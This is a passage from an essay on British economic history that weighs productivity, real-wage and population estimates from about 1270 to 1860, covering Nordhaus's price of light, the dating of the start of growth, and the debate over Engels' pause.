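Antràs and Voth were too confident when they wrote that their data would have to be wrong by "several orders of magnitudes" to bring back the old, faster estimates. When they adjusted for inflation with wholesale prices instead of consumer prices, they got TFP growth of −0.70% a year before 1801 and 1.66% from 1801 to 1831, which brings back the fast estimate for the later period. They preferred the consumer index, which covers more of what people bought, including beer, potatoes and rent.

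In this test, however, the estimates for the two halves of the period move in opposite directions, so the errors largely cancel. TFP growth over all sixty years averages about 0.3% a year with the preferred data and a little under 0.5% with wholesale prices. Feinstein's old figures, with land included, average about 0.8%. The case for slow growth over the whole period is therefore fairly strong, but the exact timing of the acceleration depends heavily on the choice of price index.

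### The price of light

The most serious objection to all these numbers is that they miss new and better goods. Price indices usually compare the same product from one year to the next, such as candles with candles or lamp oil with lamp oil, so they can leave out the gain when people switch to something better. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* gives the example of a journey people once made by ship and now make by plane. If the flight costs twice as much and people gladly pay it, it would be odd to say the price of the journey has doubled.

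William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, investigated this in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality* (1994) by measuring the price of light itself. Light is a useful test because physicists can measure it. A candle gives off about 13 lumens and an old-fashioned 60-watt bulb about 860. The cost of a lumen-hour, or one lumen for one hour, depends on the price of the fuel, the price of the lamp and how efficiently the lamp turns fuel into light. Nordhaus experimented with wood fires and ancient oil lamps to extend the series back to Babylon.

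The gains in lighting were enormous. Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* reproduces Nordhaus's figures, which show that a candle made from whale wax produced 0.10 lumens per watt and a compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 produced 68. Prehistoric people had to work 58 hours, mostly gathering wood, to get 1,000 lumen-hours, which a 60-watt bulb gives off in 70 minutes. In an interview for WFDD's *The History of Light, in 6 Minutes and 47 Seconds*, Nordhaus said that a day's labour bought 10 minutes of light in Babylon and about five hours with kerosene lamps.

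Nordhaus then compared his price of light with a conventional price index for lighting. The conventional index overstated the rise in prices since 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600. He concluded that historians may have significantly understated the growth of real wages and output.

An error of that size over about 190 years is roughly 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points a year, but its effect on GDP growth would be much smaller because people spend little on light. A typical middle-class urban household spent about 4% of its income on light in 1800 and less than 1% in the 1990s, according to econlife's *The Light Side of Economic Growth* (2018). Correcting the price of light would therefore add about 0.15 percentage points to annual growth at the start of the period and less than 0.04 by the end. If the share fell steadily, the correction would add less than a fifth to the total rise in income since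 1800.

The objection matters only if many other goods are like light. DeLong's adjustment for new goods, which multiplied growth since 1800 by four, adds about 0.7 percentage points a year. For errors of this kind to justify it, nearly a fifth of all spending would have had to be on things mismeasured as badly as light. That seems high for the whole period, though medicine and transport are plausible candidates. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in their introduction to *The Economics of New Goods*, say that electric urban transport and then motor vehicles "immeasurably increased" the value of an hour of life. In the same volume, Oi (1996), in *The Welfare Implications of Invention*, is more sceptical about novelty, pointing out that we remember the new products that survived and forget failures such as flavoured ketchup. Light is one of the survivors, so we should not treat it as typical.

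Most of the improvement in lighting efficiency came after 1830, with kerosene and then electricity. An early gas lamp was only about two and a half times as efficient as the whale-wax candle, while the fluorescent bulb was nearly 280 times as efficient as the gas lamp. Trams, cars and antibiotics also came after 1830. Better measurement would probably make the total rise in living standards since 1800 look considerably larger, but it would raise estimated growth between 1760 and 1830 much less.

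### The rest of the world

The Maddison Project does equivalent work for the whole world, collecting national estimates like Broadberry's and making them comparable. The latest version covers 169 countries up to 2022 and adds estimates for 13 countries that go back centuries before the Industrial Revolution. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre, which hosts the project, concludes from the new data that there were pockets of growth before 1820 but the world economy only started to accelerate afterwards. Even 1820 may be a little early, since world output per person hardly grew before 1850.

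Holland is an example of a pocket of growth. In the international figures that Broadberry and colleagues collected, its income per person rose from $1,454 in 1500 to $2,662 in 1600, in 1990 dollars, faster than British income grew in most of the eighteenth century. Then it stopped rising, and by 1800 it was $2,408. Italy was poorer in 1850 than it had been in 1300, and India's income fell from $792 in 1600 to $594 in 1850. Britain overtook Holland only in the nineteenth century, reaching $3,670 by 1870. Britain was unusual because its growth continued and got faster while its population grew rapidly.

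Comparing countries this way adds another source of error. Historians estimate how fast each country grew, then project its income backwards from a benchmark year in which they can compare income levels between countries, using prices in each. If the benchmark puts a country's income 20% too high, every earlier income in the series is also 20% too high, even if the growth rates are perfect. Bolt and van Zanden (2024), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, tested benchmarks from 1990 and 2011 and found that the choice matters for incomes before 1940. They kept the 1990 benchmark for the historical series, used the 2011 one for recent decades, and added a comparison of Britain and the United States in 1909. Different dollar figures for the same country and year may therefore just come from different versions of the data.

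### How wrong the early figures could be

The English figures before 1700 have some large gaps. Manorial records end in the 1490s and probate inventories begin only in the 1550s, so there are no direct data on farm output for about sixty years. The team filled this gap by estimating from wages and prices how much food people bought. They also assumed that peasants got the same yields as lords. One historian they cite thought peasant yields were lower because the lords had better land. Another put them about 11% higher because peasants had stronger reasons to work hard.

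Even England's population is uncertain before 1541. Broadberry and colleagues estimate that it was 4.8 million just before the Black Death, but other historians have put it at 6 million or more. For the same output, a population of 6 million would make income per person a fifth lower.

They have a good argument against the higher number, though. They reckon that people needed about 1,500 kilocalories a day from the main crops and animal products, and got the rest from vegetables, poultry, fish and wild food. With 4.7 million people in the first decade of the fourteenth century, the farm output they estimate would have supplied only 1,381 per person. A much larger population would have gone hungry unless the estimates of farmland or yields are also too low.

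Estimates of growth can depend as much on the choice of dates as on the data. In the preliminary figures, income per person grew 0.25% a year between 1801 and 1830 when comparing single years, but 0.42% when comparing ten-year averages. The 2010 paper gives growth of 0.57% a year from the 1650s to the 1690s, while Broadberry and de Pleijt, using the revised data and starting in the 1640s, get 0.88%. Both rates are higher than Britain's average of 0.34% between the 1690s and the 1830s. However, population was falling slightly in the late seventeenth century, and by the early nineteenth it was growing 1.4% a year.

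These errors matter less for growth rates measured over several centuries. The preliminary estimate is that English income per person grew 0.20% a year between 1270 and 1700, enough to more than double it. If income in 1270 was a fifth lower than estimated, the growth rate would be 0.25%. Economists who rely on wages instead have found no growth over this period.

The rise in income was large under any plausible error in the estimates. Linking the preliminary medieval figures to the Maddison estimates puts British income per person in 2016 at about 32 times the English level in 1300. If people in 1300 were twice as rich as Broadberry and colleagues estimated, the increase would still be sixteenfold, and almost all of it came after 1830.

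## Dating the start of growth from wages and population

Output and wages give conflicting evidence of growth in England before industrialisation. In Broadberry and colleagues' reconstructed national accounts, income per person more than doubled between 1270 and 1700. But a day's wage bought about as much in 1630 as it had in 1300. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates productivity instead of income, mainly from real wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for such a long period. It finds that productivity started growing around 1600, long before the first cotton mills.

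### One line for three centuries

Their argument starts from a scatter plot of the real wage against population, both on logarithmic scales, with a dot for each decade from the 1250s to the 1860s. Until the early seventeenth century, the dots lie close to a single downward-sloping line. England moved up the line as repeated plagues halved the population by 1450, then back down as the population recovered, and by 1630 it was almost exactly where it had been in 1300. After that, the dots move off the line, up and to the right, because population and wages rose together.

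Wages fell as population grew because land was limited, so each extra worker added less output than the one before. If farming and crafts had improved, the same number of people on the same land should have earned more in 1630 than in 1300. They didn't, which suggests that productivity was the same in both years.

To turn this into numbers, suppose that output depends on productivity *A*, a fixed amount of land *Z* and labour *L*:

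output = *A* × *Z*^*α* × *L*^(1−*α*)

Employers keep hiring until one more worker would add only as much as the wage costs. The wage then equals the last worker's contribution, which economists call the marginal product of labour. If labour grows in line with population, taking logarithms gives:

log wage = constant + log productivity − *α* × log population

Here *α* is the percentage by which wages fall when population rises by 1% and productivity stays the same. Once we know *α*, we can calculate productivity from wages and population.

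### The Black Death as a natural experiment

We can't find *α* by fitting a line through all the dots, because population also responds to the economy. Better farming methods could raise wages and let more children survive, which would make population growth look less harmful to wages than it was. We need a large change in population that wasn't caused by wages or productivity.

The Black Death of 1348 is one of the closest historical examples of this. Bouscasse and colleagues compared the 1340s with the 1360s and assumed that the plague caused nearly all the change in both wages and population. They skipped the 1350s because the Statute of Labourers of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their old level. They divided the rise in log wages by the fall in log population and got an *α* of 0.70.

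The plague reduced England's population by an estimated 32%. With *α* at 0.70 and no change in productivity, that should raise wages by about 31%, since (1/0.68)^0.70 ≈ 1.31. Halving the population should raise wages by 62%.

Real wages rose 161% between the 1270s and the 1440s. Halving the population would explain only about half of that rise, measured in logarithms. The rest must come from a larger fall in population, cheaper capital or a temporary gain in productivity, so the line relating wages to population was not perfectly fixed. But England had lost any such gain by 1600.

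By the same equation, productivity can grow substantially without raising wages if the population is also growing. England had 6 million people in 1740 and almost 20 million in 1860. With *α* at 0.70, productivity would have had to rise about 2.3-fold to keep wages from falling.

### The estimated start and speed of growth

The researchers let average productivity growth change twice in their model. They fixed one change at 1810, for the Industrial Revolution, and estimated the date of the other, which could fall anywhere between 1550 and 1800. They then made the model more realistic, first by adding capital and then by letting land become less important after 1760.

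| Productivity growth, % per decade (95% range) | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 (−1 to 2) | 4 (2 to 10) | 19 (17 to 22) |
| With capital | 0 (−1 to 1) | 3 (1 to 5) | 16 (11 to 20) |
| With capital and the falling role of land | 0 (−1 to 1) | 2 (1 to 4) | 5 (3 to 8) |

Their preferred version, in the last row, puts productivity 95% higher in 1850 than in 1500. At the rate Crafts estimated for Britain between 1950 and 1973, the same gain would take about 28 years. The growth of 5% a decade after 1810 is roughly 0.5% a year, a little above the 0.46% that Crafts calculated for 1830 to 1856 from output, capital and hours. The two estimates use very different data, so their similarity is reassuring.

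The size of the acceleration is less certain. The ranges for the last two periods overlap, and in Steinsson's summary of an earlier draft, the rates were 3% and 4% per decade, which is hardly an acceleration. Zero growth before 1600 is also only a best guess. The top of the range is 1% per decade, which would have raised productivity by about 40% between 1250 and 1600.

In the simplest version of the model, there is a 59% probability that growth began before 1640 and a 73% probability that it began before 1680. The more detailed versions favour 1600 as the starting date much more strongly.

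### Coal and the falling importance of land

The estimate of productivity growth in the nineteenth century falls from 16% to 5% a decade when land is allowed to matter less over time. If land's role is constant, England's rapid population growth should have pushed wages down hard. Wages rose instead, so productivity must have grown very fast to outweigh that pressure. If land was becoming less of a constraint, population growth would have pushed wages down less, and slower productivity growth could explain the same rise in wages.

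Coal is the main reason to think this happened. Before coal, producing energy required land to grow fodder for horses and oxen, food for people and wood for fires. According to figures from the historian E. A. Wrigley that Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce, these three sources supplied 88% of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560, but by 1850 coal supplied 92%.

| Energy use, England and Wales (petajoules) | 1560 | 1700 | 1800 | 1850 |
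|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draught animals | 21.1 | 32.8 | 34.3 | 50.1 |
| People | 14.9 | 27.3 | 41.8 | 67.8 |
| Firewood | 21.5 | 22.5 | 18.5 | 2.2 |
| Wind and water | 0.8 | 2.4 | 13.8 | 26.1 |
| Coal | 6.9 | 84.0 | 408.7 | 1,689.1 |

They used rents to estimate how fast land lost importance in production. In their model, total rents rise in step with total wages if land stays equally important. After 1760, the number of workers and the stock of capital grew very fast, but rents rose only modestly. From this they infer that land's weight in production fell from 0.54 before industrialisation to 0.29 by 1860. (The 0.54 is below 0.70 because part of the effect of population on wages now runs through capital.) Doubling the population would cut wages by about 38% with the pre-industrial weights and by about 27% with those of 1860.

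Much of the faster growth in output therefore came from escaping the land constraint, which the model doesn't count as productivity growth. But steam engines were a new technology too. Bouscasse and colleagues acknowledge that whether the change is called "productivity" or "structural change" depends on how detailed the model is. So the 5% a decade doesn't measure the total contribution of new technology.

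The table also shows that coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, mostly as a replacement for firewood. Yet the model holds the importance of land constant until the 1760s, because the data needed to vary it are missing. Some of the productivity growth estimated for the seventeenth century may therefore really be an early stage of the same move away from dependence on land.

Land's weight of 0.54 is also surprisingly high next to Antràs and Voth's 0.15 and Broadberry's usual 0.2. Those weights are based on land's share of income, which can understate land's effect on wages if workers and land are hard to substitute for each other. With a plausible figure for how easily one replaces the other, the simple model implies a land share of 0.46, which still leaves most of the gap. In support of the high figure, the researchers got similar results when they estimated the slope from all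 six centuries of data without singling out the Black Death.

### Slow feedback and earlier golden ages

In a Malthusian economy, higher wages make the population grow, which eventually brings wages back down. Bouscasse and colleagues found that this took a very long time in England. In the version of their model that accounts for changes in days worked, doubling real income added only about 6 percentage points to each decade's population growth.

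When a plague cuts the population below its normal level, wages rise, which helps the population recover. In one version of the estimate, each decade closes only about 6% of the remaining gap, so half of it is left after 115 years. In the main version, which assumes constant days worked, this half-life is 356 years. The estimates differ so much because the data provide little information about how strongly wages affect population growth, and the main version is consistent with no effect at all. Two earlier studies of England found half-lives of 107 and 431 years.

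Slow feedback leaves room for long periods of prosperity. If productivity keeps growing, wages rise until population growth is fast enough to cancel out further gains. In the version with changing days worked, the long-run wage is:

log wage = productivity growth / (*α* × *γ*) + constant

where *γ* measures how strongly population growth responds to income. With *α* at its preindustrial value of 0.49 and *γ* at 0.09, productivity growth of 3% a decade eventually doubles the wage, and 6% a decade quadruples it. With *α* at its 1860 value of 0.22 in this version, growth of 6% would raise the wage 18-fold, even if richer families had never started having fewer children. When productivity stops growing, wages drift back down over several centuries.

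The historical sociologist Jack Goldstone calls such episodes "efflorescences". Holland is the best-documented example. According to Goldstone's *Dating the Great Divergence* (2021), its income per person rose about 56% from the 1540s to the 1590s, while its population grew 37%. Services rose from 48% of output to 65% in about twenty years. Broadberry and Zhai, in *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (2025), estimate that Dutch TFP grew 0.78% a year between the 1540s and 1620s, much faster than English productivity did in the early nineteenth century. They credit better ships, water control and trade. A new kind of fishing boat, the herring buss, let crews gut, salt and barrel their catch at sea.

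Then Dutch TFP fell by almost 1% a year for four decades. Income per person was only 4.4% higher in the first years of the nineteenth century than in the 1590s. This fits weak Malthusian feedback, though Holland's population also shrank by about a seventh after the 1670s, which would have helped keep incomes up.

In Song China, by contrast, technology improved without raising average income. Between the 980s and 1120s, ironworkers smelted with coke, and farmers adopted fast-ripening Champa rice from Southeast Asia. Around the capital, Kaifeng, income per person was more than twice the British level. Broadberry and Zhai put Chinese TFP growth in this period at 0.13% a year, but population grew 0.87% a year, faster than farmland or capital, and average income fell slightly, by 0.09% a year. The technical progress therefore doesn't show up in income per person.

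The Chinese figures are much rougher than the Dutch ones. Broadberry and Zhai had to assume that capital grew as fast as output, and they used the number of book titles to measure education. Income estimates are also still being revised. In *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021) corrected their data on government and farmland, which lowered their estimates of average income by 13.8% for the Ming dynasty (1400–1620) but by only 2.6% for the Song. A revision could easily eliminate TFP growth as low as 0.13% a year.

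### How much the wage evidence can bear

The method assumes that wages equalled the marginal product of labour, which Robinson (2023) called a very strong assumption in *Discussion of “When did Growth Begin?”*. He noted that many medieval peasants were copyholders, who held land from a lord on customary terms, and that villages farmed open fields and shared commons. He also cited women's wages after the Black Death as evidence that the labour market was not very competitive.

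If employers always paid the same fraction of what workers produced, the results wouldn't change, because the fraction would become part of the constant. But if the fraction rose over time, fairer pay would look like higher productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues argue that any such change was probably slow, so the error would be small. They also used the wages of unskilled building workers, who were freer to choose their employers than serfs were.

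But their own estimate of productivity growth is small too. Suppose workers received 80% of their marginal product in 1600 and all of it by 1800. That change alone would look like productivity growth of about 1% a decade, roughly half of the estimated 2%. Nobody knows whether pay changed by this much, but the slow growth of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries is more vulnerable to this objection than the researchers suggest. Only a much bigger change could produce the growth estimated after 1810.

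Labour may not have grown in line with population, because the number of days each person worked may have changed. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate that people worked far fewer days after the Black Death and that the working year then grew longer over several centuries. Including their figures doesn't change the estimated starting date, but it raises estimated productivity growth to 3% a decade for 1600 to 1800 and 6% a decade after 1810, because more labour on the same land would otherwise have pushed wages lower. The size of the change in the working year is disputed, and an earlier study by Clark and Ysbrand Van Der Werf found only modest changes.

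Population figures provide some evidence that the working year grew longer. England's population more than tripled between 1740 and 1860, which is hard to explain with weak feedback and modest gains in daily wages. If people also worked more days, their yearly incomes rose much more than their daily wages, and the model predicts most of the increase in population.

The choice of wage series matters less. Bouscasse and colleagues found similar results, with some differences in the early centuries, when they used wages for farm workers, wages for skilled builders, Robert Allen's more pessimistic series for the period after 1770, and the incomes of workers on yearly contracts. Gregory Clark produced several of these series, so they may share errors. The Hoover Institution's *Comments on When Did Growth Begin?* (2023) still list settling "the wage question" as a task for economic historians,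 and warn against confusing London with the rest of England.

The population estimates for the period before 1540 are also weak. Clark's published estimates assume that productivity did not grow between 1520 and 1540, so using them would have been circular. Bouscasse and colleagues instead used his underlying trend, which comes from village and manor records, and estimated the overall level with their model. Lowering the population before the plague from 6 million to Broadberry and colleagues' 4.8 million would reduce estimated productivity in 1300 by about 14%. Spread over the 330 years to 1630, that would add only about 0.5% a decade to productivity growth, which helps explain why Bouscasse and colleagues' results barely changed when they tried the lower population figures.

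### Clark's flat series and Broadberry's early growth

Clark used similar wage figures, but in his series English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Like Antràs and Voth, he averaged changes in wages, rents and returns to capital, but he went back to 1209. In *The macroeconomic aggregates for England, 1209-2008*, he describes the very high levels of medieval output and efficiency as a puzzle. He also wrote that the swings in his series, if real, were "quite inexplicable".

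Some of the puzzle came from an error in Clark's original series, which created a false drop of about 22% between 1540 and 1550. Clark later corrected the error. Bouscasse and colleagues found that much of the remaining difference before 1600 comes from how he weighted the inputs. He used the weights from the start of each period, while they averaged the weights from the start and end.

Another problem is that medieval rents are hard to measure, because lords and tenants had complicated arrangements. Between 1250 and 1500, rents fell 32% in Clark's first version but rose 45% in the second. Bouscasse and colleagues avoided the problem by not using rents before 1760. Their result also fits better with Allen's estimate that farm productivity alone was 162% higher in 1850 than in 1500. On balance, Clark's flat series is less believable than theirs.

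Clark's evidence is more damaging to the idea of continuous growth from 1270. In *The long march of history*, Clark (2007) found that English farm workers were already highly productive in the Middle Ages. Broadberry and colleagues' national accounts, by contrast, require farm output to grow fourfold between 1270 and 1870. In a later article, *Growth or stagnation?*, Clark argued that the true increase must have been much smaller. His tests included whether harvests in 1300 would have provided enough work for everyone available and whether workers produced enough to cover their wages. If medieval farms produced more than Broadberry and colleagues estimate, incomes started higher and grew less.

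Even if the national accounts are right, they don't show steady growth. Goldstone calculates that England's income per person rose 135% between 1270 and 1750, but nearly all of the increase came in 1350–1400 and 1650–1700. Without those two half-centuries, the rise would have been 12.4%. Population fell in both periods, and the first surge is what we would expect if the plague raised wages by reducing the population, without changing the relationship between the two.

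Longer working years can explain much of the remaining conflict between rising income and flat daily wages, since people could earn more in a year without producing more per day. Broadberry and Zhai estimate that income per person was about 25% higher in the 1640s than in the 1340s, but that people worked about 45% more days, so output per day worked was lower.

Broadberry and Zhai's productivity estimates also point to a later start than 1270:

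| Period | British TFP growth (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1340s–1400s | 0.25 |
| 1400s–1450s | −0.35 |
| 1450s–1640s | −0.19 |
| 1640s–1690s | 0.49 |
| 1690s–1830s | 0.31 |
| 1830s–1860s | 0.36 |

If these estimates are taken literally, productivity was about a third lower in the 1640s than three centuries earlier. It is hard to believe that England lost so much technical knowledge. Part of the fall arises because Broadberry and Zhai count extra schooling as an input, so measured productivity drops if schooling raised output less than they assume. Their low weight on land may also make gains from the plague look like better methods, and later losses look like worse ones. But productivity grew in every period after the 1640s, which is fairly close to Bouscasse and colleagues' result.

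Goldstone dates the start of modern growth much later, to around 1800. He regards the surge of 1650–1700 as another efflorescence, a temporary burst of growth, driven by exports of lighter woollen cloth. Growth in income per person then fell to 0.18% a year in the first half of the eighteenth century. He also argues that Broadberry and colleagues overstate farm output after 1750, and that correcting this would cut income growth in the second half of the century from 0.39% to 0.20% a year.

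This is partly a disagreement about what should count as the start. Goldstone looks for strong growth in income per person while population also grows. Productivity can rise for a long time before that happens, because a larger population absorbs much of the gain. Productivity growth could therefore have started in the seventeenth century even though incomes grew slowly in the eighteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain Engels' pause by population growth instead of profits.

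### What an early start rules out

The wage and population evidence counts most clearly against the theory that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 started English growth. Douglass North and Barry Weingast had argued that the revolution made property more secure by forcing the Crown to share power with Parliament and the courts. But in Bouscasse and colleagues' simplest estimates, productivity had already risen 34% between 1600 and 1680. It grew 4.2% a decade in the forty years before 1680 and 4.5% a decade from then until 1810, so there was no obvious jump in growth after the revolution.

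The Civil War, which began in 1642, is harder to rule out as the trigger than the events of 1688. A start in 1600 would be too early for both, but a start in the 1640s would be too early only for 1688. Broadberry and Zhai's figures have growth starting in the 1640s, and according to Robinson, Clark also dates the change to the 1630s or 1640s.

Robinson defends the importance of political institutions by treating 1688 as one step in a longer process. The Tudors had reformed the government in the 1530s, Parliament restricted royal monopolies in 1623, and more people voted in the early seventeenth century than in the eighteenth. This is plausible, but it makes the theory much harder to test, because if institutions improved gradually for 150 years, almost any starting date for growth would fit.

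Other possible causes also fit a start around 1600, so we can't tell from the date alone which ones mattered. Henry VIII had seized and sold the monasteries' land. Printing had made books much cheaper, and more people could read. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670 as foreign trade expanded, and merchants founded the East India Company in 1600. Allen emphasises the yeomen, farmers who had gained secure rights to their land and so had a reason to improve it.

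The cause of the rise in productivity is also unclear. Robinson points out that the new crops and seed drills of the agricultural revolution came too late to explain it, and that the seventeenth century, with its cold climate, was an odd time for farming to improve. Enclosure of common land, rural industry and overseas trade are all possible explanations, but he regards the rise as a puzzle.

Later events still mattered after an early start. Holland's productivity grew faster than England's and then stopped, so England also needed something to keep growth going. In Allen's account, growth in the seventeenth century left England with high wages and a large coal industry, which made it profitable to invent machines that saved labour and burned coal. Those machines then weakened the limit that land had placed on every earlier golden age.

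## Whether ordinary people became better off, and when

Almost nobody disputes that industrialisation eventually made British workers much better off, but there is disagreement about when. According to Econlib, pessimists see no marked improvement until the 1840s or 1850s, while most optimists think living standards were rising by the 1810s or 1820s. Friedrich Engels, who wrote about English factory workers in 1845, accused industrialists of growing rich on their workers' misery. Economists now call the early industrial decades, when wages supposedly lagged behind output per worker, "Engels' pause".

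### How far wages fell behind

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared what were then the most widely used estimates. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose 46%, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose only 12%. Over the next sixty years, wages grew faster than output, with real wages up 123% and output per worker up 90%. Carl Benedikt Frey repeated the 1780–1840 figures in *The Technology Trap* (2019) as a warning about what AI could do to workers.

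In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) found a much smaller gap. He recalculated the 46% using Allen's method and got 39%. The newer national accounts by Broadberry and colleagues give 38%. The 12% comes from Charles Feinstein's wage index, but Allen had already revised the prices in that index, which raises the gain to 18%.

Crafts then set out the figures decade by decade, keeping Feinstein's money wages throughout:

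| Year (1770 = 100) | Output per worker | Wages adjusted for the price of output | Wages adjusted for the cost of living |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 104.0 | 97.0 | 105.2 |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 104.2 | 109.3 |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 112.2 | 111.6 |
| 1830 | 124.7 | 124.3 | 114.3 |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 139.8 | 127.1 |
| 1850 | 154.3 | 165.3 | 148.9 |

By 1820, fifty years of industrialisation had raised output per worker by 15.9% and workers' purchasing power by 11.6%. Wages had grown slowly mainly because output per worker had grown slowly. Wages fell further behind output per worker in the 1820s and 1830s but had nearly caught up by 1850, so Engels was writing near the end of the worst period for workers.

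### Bread prices and cloth prices

The last two columns of the table use the same money wages but different price indices. The cost of living is the right index for measuring what workers could buy, but we need the price of what they produced to measure their share of output, because employers paid wages out of sales.

Suppose a weaver makes 10 yards of cloth a day, which sell for a shilling a yard, and earns 6 shillings, or 60% of sales. Better machinery then doubles output to 20 yards, but the price of cloth halves. The day's cloth still sells for 10 shillings and the weaver still earns 6, so the weaver's share is unchanged. If bread costs a shilling a loaf throughout, the wage also buys six loaves both before and after. Someone who compared the unchanged wage in bread with the doubled output of cloth would wrongly conclude that the weaver's share had fallen to 30%.

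Cotton cloth and other British exports got much cheaper, but workers spent much of their income on food. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of British exports relative to imports fell by 44%, so foreign customers got part of the benefit of British productivity.

Crafts calculated labour's share of national income by starting from 55.8% in 1800 and adjusting it for the growth of wages relative to output per worker. For 1840, this gives:

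55.8% × (139.8 / 104.2) ÷ (143.9 / 113.8) = 59.2%

Allen had no price index for output as a whole, so he used wages adjusted for the cost of living. He got 49.0% for 1840 and 44.4% for 1860. Crafts's figure for 1860 is 60.2%, although his printed indices imply about 62%.

The choice of price index explains less than half of this gap. With wages adjusted for the cost of living and Crafts's output figures, labour's share in 1860 would still be about 55%. Much of the remaining difference comes from output per worker, which rises 44% between 1800 and 1860 in Crafts's data and almost 70% at the growth rates Allen used.

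Allen had also anticipated the objection about prices and checked his result using money wages and money incomes, which need no price index. Labour's share still fell, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841, but this check relied on Deane and Cole's old estimates of profits and rents. Allen later used contemporaries' tables of the number and income of families in each class to estimate labour's share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. An independent estimate for 1856 is 57.8%. A steep fall to 44% therefore looks unlikely.

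Crafts estimates that profits rose from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, while land rents fell from 21.8% to 8.5%. On these figures, industrialists gained mostly at the expense of landowners.

### The more optimistic wage series

Other researchers have found larger wage gains. Crafts lists several estimates for 1780 to 1840, when output per worker rose 38%:

| Estimate | Pay | Prices | Real wage growth |
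|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | Manual workers' earnings | His own retail price index | 12% |
| Allen | Feinstein's earnings | Best parts of Feinstein's and Clark's indices | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | Men on yearly contracts | Allen's basket of goods | 35% |
| Clark | Several occupations, including building | His own index | 46.5% |

(Averaging five years around each date raises Allen's figure to 21%.)

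Clark's earlier long-run series, built from builders' wages in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005), shows no trend in real wages before 1800. His later, broader estimates in *The macroeconomic aggregates for England, 1209-2008* show wages growing faster than output per person during industrialisation, with unskilled workers gaining the most.

Clark's estimates of real wages grow faster than Feinstein's mainly because Clark used different prices. In *Pessimism Preserved*, Allen compared the two price indices item by item. He thought some of Clark's changes were improvements but many made the index worse. When he combined the best parts of each, the resulting index was much closer to Feinstein's.

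Allen also disputed Clark's estimate of national income. Clark measured rents from new leases, which rise before average rents during inflation. During the wars with France, this would have made total income in 1801 look too high and its later growth too slow. Wages would then have seemed to keep up with national income better than they did. Allen still found a pause when he used Clark's wage estimates, but it was milder.

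The price estimates are not settled either. Most indices use a fixed basket of goods, which can overstate the rise in living costs when people switch to things that are getting cheaper. Horrell (2023), in *Household consumption patterns and the consumer price index, England, 1260–1869*, built an index whose basket changes with what households bought. It broadly matches the older indices before industrialisation, but LSE's *Household consumption patterns and the consumer price index, England, 1260–1869* (2024) reports that it diverges from both Allen's and Clark's from the later eighteenth century, the period in dispute.

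In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2018) used records of 6,800 payments to unskilled men hired by the year between 1260 and 1850. Most wage series instead record pay per day, so researchers have to guess how many days people worked, usually 250 a year. Many of the men hired by the year also got food and lodging, which Humphries and Weisdorf valued at the price of Allen's "respectability" basket, which contains 2,500 kilocalories of food and drink a day, plus clothing, light, fuel and rent.

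Humphries and Weisdorf then divided total pay by the price of the same basket. Food and lodging therefore always count as one basket, and all growth in the series comes from cash pay. By about 1850, cash made up around 70% of pay, so a man's income bought about 3.3 baskets. They estimate that a couple with three children needed 3.25 baskets, and that men could not support such a family on their own in any earlier century.

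The weakness of this series is that yearly contracts were becoming unusual. By 1871, only 16% of hired farm workers were live-in servants. Humphries and Weisdorf assume that other unskilled workers earned about as much in a year, because otherwise people would have switched jobs. This seems reasonable over centuries but less so for the 1820s, when a weaver could lose his living much faster than he could find a job on a farm. Crafts saw no good reason to prefer either their wage data or Clark's to Feinstein's.

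None of these series covers everyone. The University of Leeds' *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* points out that evidence on pay is harder to find for women than for men. If a wife lost her income from hand spinning when the mills opened, her husband's wage could rise while the family got poorer.

### Profits or population?

Allen explains the pause by a shortage of capital. In his model, workers and capital are poor substitutes for each other, so new technology raises output only if investment grows along with it. Mills needed machines, and their workers needed houses and streets. When technical progress accelerated after 1800, capital became scarce relative to what the economy could use, and the profit rate rose from about 10% to over 20%. Workers saved almost nothing, so the money for new investment had to come from profits and rents:

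investment as a share of income = 0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × rent share

In this account, the rising profit share increased inequality but also financed more investment, which drove growth. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the new technology, wages began to rise in line with output, and inequality stopped rising.

But the mechanism depends heavily on the disputed income shares. With Allen's shares, the formula shows investment rising from 7.5% of income in 1780 to 9.3% in 1840. With Crafts's shares, it rises only from 7.2% to 7.3%, so something other than rising profits would have to explain why Britain invested more. The model is also not evidence that labour's share fell, because Allen chose its parameters to fit a drop of ten percentage points between 1770 and 1860.

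Crafts instead emphasises population growth, which rose from about 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. Before industrialisation, population could grow by a little under 0.5% a year without wages falling. By 1820 Britain had about 35% more people than growth at that rate would have produced. Each extra 1% of population had once lowered wages by about 0.7%, so Crafts reckons that wages should have fallen by about 25% (about 20% if the effect is compounded). They rose 12% instead, which he considers quite a good outcome.

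Bouscasse and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their model of wages and population. Allen's own simulation partly supports this conclusion, because the pause disappeared when he removed population growth. With fewer new workers to equip and house, the economy could meet its need for capital without a large shift of income towards profits. But he points out that population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising steadily.

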